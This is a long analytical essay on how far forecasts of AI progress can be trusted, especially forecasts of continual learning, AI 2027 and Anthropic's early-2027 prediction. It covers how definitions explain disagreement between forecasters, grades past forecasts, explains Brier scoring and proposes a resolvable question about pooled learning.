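More traders do not help if the question is vague. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) drew 248 traders across a long list of events, including "A significant advance in continual learning". The author explained that a model should remember facts and skills for a long time "like a human", without the egregious memory errors that agents were making at the time. When someone linked to a new continual learning benchmark, another trader asked what score would count as a yes, but neither the benchmark nor the question set a threshold.

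### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The people in the first table are often predicting different things. Mowshowitz's forecast requires only that written skills and long contexts work well enough, and "within the year" could mean by the end of 2026 or by February 2027. Mowshowitz sees little point in training lessons into a model's weights, because a better model comes out every few months and the training would have to start again. Patel's bet requires much more, because after six months an AI video editor would have to understand Patel's preferences and audience as deeply as a human editor would, and the same would have to be true in every other white-collar job.

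Sorting the clearest forecasts by what they require gives three groups.

| What has to happen | Dates | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, skills and long contexts work well enough | Mowshowitz, end of 2026 or early 2027; Lambert, early 2027 | A few months |
| A developer keeps updating a leading model's weights | AI 2027, January 2027; Manifold traders, slightly better than even odds by the end of 2027 | About a year |
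| AIs learn white-collar work as well as people do | Kokotajlo, end of 2028; Patel, 2032 | About four years |

The dates given for continual learning run from 2026 to about 2035, a spread of nine years. When they are grouped by definition, the largest difference within a group is about four years, so definitions account for a little over half of the spread. Patel's newer range of five to ten years, from the December essay, changes this only slightly, because its midpoint is mid-2033, four and a half years after Kokotajlo's date. Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about whether AIs will automate research first.

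Karpathy gave the latest date and Douglas the earliest, and neither fits neatly into any group. Karpathy's decade covers a list of problems, including agents' limited intelligence and their trouble using computers, so continual learning could be solved well before it ends. Transformer also quotes Karpathy's view that the field is "three or four or five" major papers away from solving continual learning. That sounds closer than a decade, although nobody knows how long those papers will take to write.

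Douglas did not define a "satisfying" solution. If Douglas meant that notes and context would work well enough, the forecast belongs with Mowshowitz's and hardly conflicts with Patel's. If Douglas meant learning at a human level, forecasts in the third group range from 2026 to 2033, and differences in definition explain only about a quarter of the original nine-year range.

The definition also affects what a date implies about pooling. Good notes would let companies build better experience libraries almost at once. Regular weight updates would let them train a shared model on many customers' work, if the customers agreed. Patel's explosion needs the third and hardest kind of learning, plus a way to merge the lessons. So 2028 and 2032 are better read as the earliest dates by which it could have even odds of happening than as predictions of when it would.

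## How far can such predictions be trusted?

In December 2025, Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would probably be solved in 2026. This forecast has the earliest deadline, which is now less than four weeks away. Whether he was right will depend on what "solved" means.

| Meaning of "solved" | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents carry useful notes from one job to the next | Several leading products do this | Right, but some already did it in 2025 |
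| A general assistant's weights learn from daily use | No leading lab appears to offer this | Wrong, unless a lab releases it this month |
| An AI learns a new job as well as a person does | Agents still fail many tests of this | Wrong |

The middle reading seems fairest, because coding agents already kept notes when Douglas spoke, so a forecast about notes would have predicted very little. On the middle reading, the forecast was almost certainly wrong. Transformer reports that some people online wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something the public didn't, but if they did, nothing of the kind has reached customers.

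The most realistic recent test of learning a job is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), written by more than 50 professionals. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments from one occupation. In one task, an agent maintains an old chip design. It first works out which bug fixes the chip needs, and by the fifth assignment it writes a notice of known faults for customers, using tests it ran earlier. The agent keeps its notes and skill files throughout, but its weights don't change. It must meet every requirement to pass an assignment, and it must pass each assignment to reach the next.

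The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments and finished 28 of the 120 ladders, with one chance to revise each failed attempt. The 47.7 per cent understates how well it did on the assignments it attempted, because an agent that fails the second assignment also gets zero for the three it never saw. Opus 5 attempted 378 assignments and passed 286, or 76 per cent. The score also mixes learning with ability, since a very capable agent could pass many assignments without learning much from earlier ones. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a test comes close to measuring continual learning only if feedback improves later behaviour and there are matched controls.

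Asawa and colleagues did use such controls, and their results varied widely between tasks. Claude Code with an older model achieved 65 per cent of the possible improvement at predicting sales and 44 per cent at querying the unfamiliar database, but averaged only 24 per cent across all six tasks. Someone who works with databases might reasonably call the problem half solved, while an epidemiologist would see almost no progress.

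Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would be good enough, and that this would be clear within the year. The first part has held up fairly well, since most products rely on skills and context, and models are getting better at judging which notes matter. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Claude ignores an irrelevant note about an apple, whereas Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, always mentions it. But the matter is not yet clear. In June, Patel was still calling on-the-job learning the next big breakthrough, and investors are funding start-ups that retrain weights. Even if Mowshowitz has until February, the argument seems unlikely to be settled in the two months left.

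### AI 2027 so far

AI 2027 contains many more predictions that people can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75 per cent. They had predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. Their prediction for OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion when the real figure was about $20 billion.

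Even when predictions are numerical, their score depends on the scoring method. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent for 2025, while grouping them by category first gives about 65. The length of programming tasks that AIs can complete had grown at 1.04 times the expected pace when compared with the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times when compared with their published graph, which contained an error.

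On November 5, 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its researchers had access to internal data and spent 11 weeks on the investigation. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The researchers thought AI was responsible for most of the increase.

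Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, their own model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. The August forecast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported little change in the dates and slightly more confidence in them.

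All the authors now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such an AI would presumably have to learn new jobs well, so Kokotajlo has probably also moved up his date for continual learning, which was the end of 2028.

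It is too early to check the scenario's predictions about learning. In January 2027, its fictional company starts updating a model's weights daily, and Anthropic does not seem close to doing that. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. That is a new model every month or two, although Anthropic may also make smaller updates that METR did not list.

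### Too early, then too late

For decades, people were better known for expecting AI too soon than too late. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open, so a reader could not tell good predictions from bad by their form. The paper also reported that experts' dates were no different from other people's. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed it was a mistake.

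More recent forecasts, when wrong, have mostly been too late rather than too early. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the computing that human-level AI might need with the growth in what developers could afford, and arrived at a forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this date was about twenty years too late, even though most of Cotra's assumptions were right.

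In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favourable picture of a different group, the people who answered a survey about 2025. The table includes examples from both sources and one from the same survey reported by Lifland and Kokotajlo.

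| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
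| More than 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| 2025 survey | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| 2025 survey | 62% on Cybench, a hacking test, by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| 2025 survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% |

Whether "almost everyone" expected too little therefore depends on who was asked and how far ahead they were predicting. The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath for 2025. Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave a figure for the end of 2026 that AI passed a year early.

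State of AI Report, an annual review, has an unusually complete public record, having graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions cover politics and business as well as technology. The 48 per cent hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time, because anyone can score highly by predicting things that are nearly certain.

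### Benchmarks and new methods

The fact that people underestimated FrontierMath scores doesn't show that continual learning will also come sooner than people think, because forecasting a benchmark score and forecasting a new method are different tasks. Those who underestimated FrontierMath were extending a curve and got its slope wrong. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the early forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the scores, because when a model improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

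A learning method that does not exist yet has no curve to extend, so nobody can make either mistake about it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, estimates that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in AI programming happen about once every ten years. If they arrive at random, the chance of at least one in any two years is about 18 per cent. Steady progress on benchmarks doesn't by itself raise that chance.

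Benchmarks also mostly test work that a model can practise repeatedly, unlike a court case. Although forecasters have underestimated some things, Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

AI's progress in mathematics is the strongest reason to doubt this distinction. Many people thought that new mathematics needed a kind of insight that exam problems did not. Todd expected such a gap and put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at only 7 per cent. The gap turned out to be small. Sceptics about continual learning could be making the same mistake. The comparison is limited, though, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a lawyer drew the right lesson from losing a trial.

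METR's findings matter more here than the benchmark scores. If AI has nearly doubled the speed of research at one leading company, researchers there may find a learning method sooner, as Kokotajlo argued. That is a good reason to move the predicted dates somewhat earlier, but not by the factor by which people misjudged FrontierMath.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research tried to make this forecast checkable. It concluded that such an AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work at most companies, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AIs were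 obviously incapable of any of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed.

Redwood Research put the chance that Anthropic's prediction would come true at about 6 per cent. It compressed the AI 2027 scenario to fit Anthropic's date and worked out the milestones this would require. Research engineers would have to work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and AIs would have to take over their jobs almost completely by December. Existing trends pointed to much slower progress.

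Evidence since then has favoured Anthropic's prediction. Staff using the company's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and programmers have overestimated such gains before. But METR's estimate is well above what Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected. He thought AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

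A 6 per cent chance now looks too low. The full forecast still seems more likely to be wrong than right, because even Lifland and colleagues see only a 35 to 65 per cent chance that white-collar work will be automated by the end of 2027, six months after Redwood Research's test date.

#### Scoring a probability

Anthropic did not give a probability. Some of its statements ("we expect") sound like more than 50 per cent, and others ("could") sound like much less. Redwood Research assumed about 50 per cent, which makes it possible to compare the two forecasts using the Brier score:

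Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If powerful AI does not arrive by July 2027, Anthropic scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, and Redwood Research scores (0.06 − 0)² = 0.0036. If it does arrive, Anthropic still scores 0.25, but Redwood Research scores (0.06 − 1)² = 0.88. A confident forecast therefore scores much better than a 50% forecast if it is right, and much worse if it is wrong.

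The score rewards people for giving the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by rounding down to zero. But one result is weak evidence of skill. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 6 per cent chance still happen about one time in 17, so a fair comparison needs dozens of forecasts. Most people who have given dates for continual learning have given one or two.

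The formula requires a number, so it can't score a word such as "probably". The penalty for a miss would be 0.36 if Douglas meant 60 per cent and 0.81 if Douglas meant 90 per cent.

### Other weaknesses of informal forecasts

A vaguely worded forecast can also come true without meaning what listeners thought it meant. In early 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Redwood Research found that the 90 per cent prediction had not come true. However, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the head of Claude Code was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. Amodei had not specified whose code would count. The share of code written by AI also did not measure what most people cared about. When AI was already writing a large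 part of Anthropic's code in 2025, staff said it made them only 20 to 40 per cent faster.

Amodei and Douglas both work for a company that gains when people believe AI will soon be much more capable. The METR report, from which Anthropic had removed some material, appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models. A commercial interest is a reason to trust a forecast less, but company insiders also see results that nobody else sees.

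Todd found that a good rule of thumb was to assume that anything company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. By the same rule, Douglas's one-year forecast becomes one to three years, which gives a date between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. This is only a rough guide, because the rule comes from a period of steady progress on known methods.

Several forecasts that agree may all rest on one piece of evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how many forecasters, including those behind *AI 2027*, brought their dates forward after the METR report. Because they were responding to the same report, they will all be wrong if METR has overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, and they cannot check the parts that Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He also says the forecasters should have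 changed their dates sooner, because the companies had been reporting much the same thing for months.

Readers often take a scenario for a prediction. Observer wrote in April 2026 that one year remained until AI 2027's "prophesied AGI moment", although the authors' median dates had been later than 2027 from the start. When they revised their model in December 2025, newspapers reported that the end of humanity had been postponed. But the Croatian site tportal, in *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* ("AI could be 'the last technology humanity builds'"), included Daniel Kokotajlo's explanation that the group's estimates had always been later than 2027. Someone who remembered only the title would have judged the authors wrong about a date that wasn't their best guess, and might give them too much credit if AGI arrives in 2027.

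Prediction markets avoid some of these problems because they have written rules and produce a number. But the Manifold market on weight learning by 2027 had three traders, and its title and rules gave deadlines a year apart. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that even well-known markets cover few topics and that people exploit the exact wording of the rules.

### A question that could be settled

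The prediction "AIs will pool what they learn by 2028" has most of these faults. In a weak sense it is already true, because agents share notes and Cursor trains one model on all its users' sessions. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether the prediction came true.

One prediction in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that an agent that has worked for customers for a month will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, without any upgrade to its model. Halving the failure rate would be a gain of 50 per cent on Asawa and colleagues' measure, about twice the best average they found. But an agent could do this by learning only from its own work, so the prediction doesn't test pooling. It also doesn't specify who will choose the tasks.

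A better version might read:

> By December 31, 2027, will a company be selling an AI agent that passes the following test? Two versions of the agent are built on the same model. One learns for 30 days from its work at 100 or more separately owned organizations, and the other learns for 30 days from its work at only one. Both then attempt at least 400 unpublished tasks from ten or more occupations, set in organizations new to both. The agent passes if the first version fails at least 25 per cent less often than the second. The answer is yes if METR, Epoch AI or the UK's AI Security Institute publishes such a result by March 31, 2028, and no otherwise.

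Comparing the pooled agent with one that learned at a single organization separates the effect of pooling from that of ordinary learning on the job. If the single-organization agent failed 40 per cent of the tasks, the pooled one would have to fail no more than 30 per cent, or a quarter fewer. With 400 tasks, a difference that large would be very unlikely to come from luck. The best system in Asawa and colleagues' tests gained about a quarter from its own experience, so the question is whether other agents' experience can add as much again. The lessons may be shared as notes or as weights, because the question concerns only the result.

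The tasks have to be unpublished because developers could train on public ones. *Continual Learning Exam*, for instance, offers its tasks for training as well as testing. The three extra months give testers time to examine a product released in December.

The main drawback is that the answer would also be no if nobody ran the test. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance of a yes assuming one of the three groups runs it. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to Alexander, so a crowd of traders is no longer necessary for a good estimate on a clear question. But it is still unclear how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions.

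To show that pooling compounds, the testers would have to keep the underlying model fixed and repeat the test every few months as the pool grew, because a single yes would not be enough. Suppose we measure knowledge as the inverse of the failure rate, and the pooled agent's failures fall from 40 to 20 per cent in the first period. If the pool then kept adding the same amount of knowledge each period, failures would fall to about 13 per cent and then to 10. If knowledge compounded instead, doubling each period, failures would fall to 10 per cent and then to 5.
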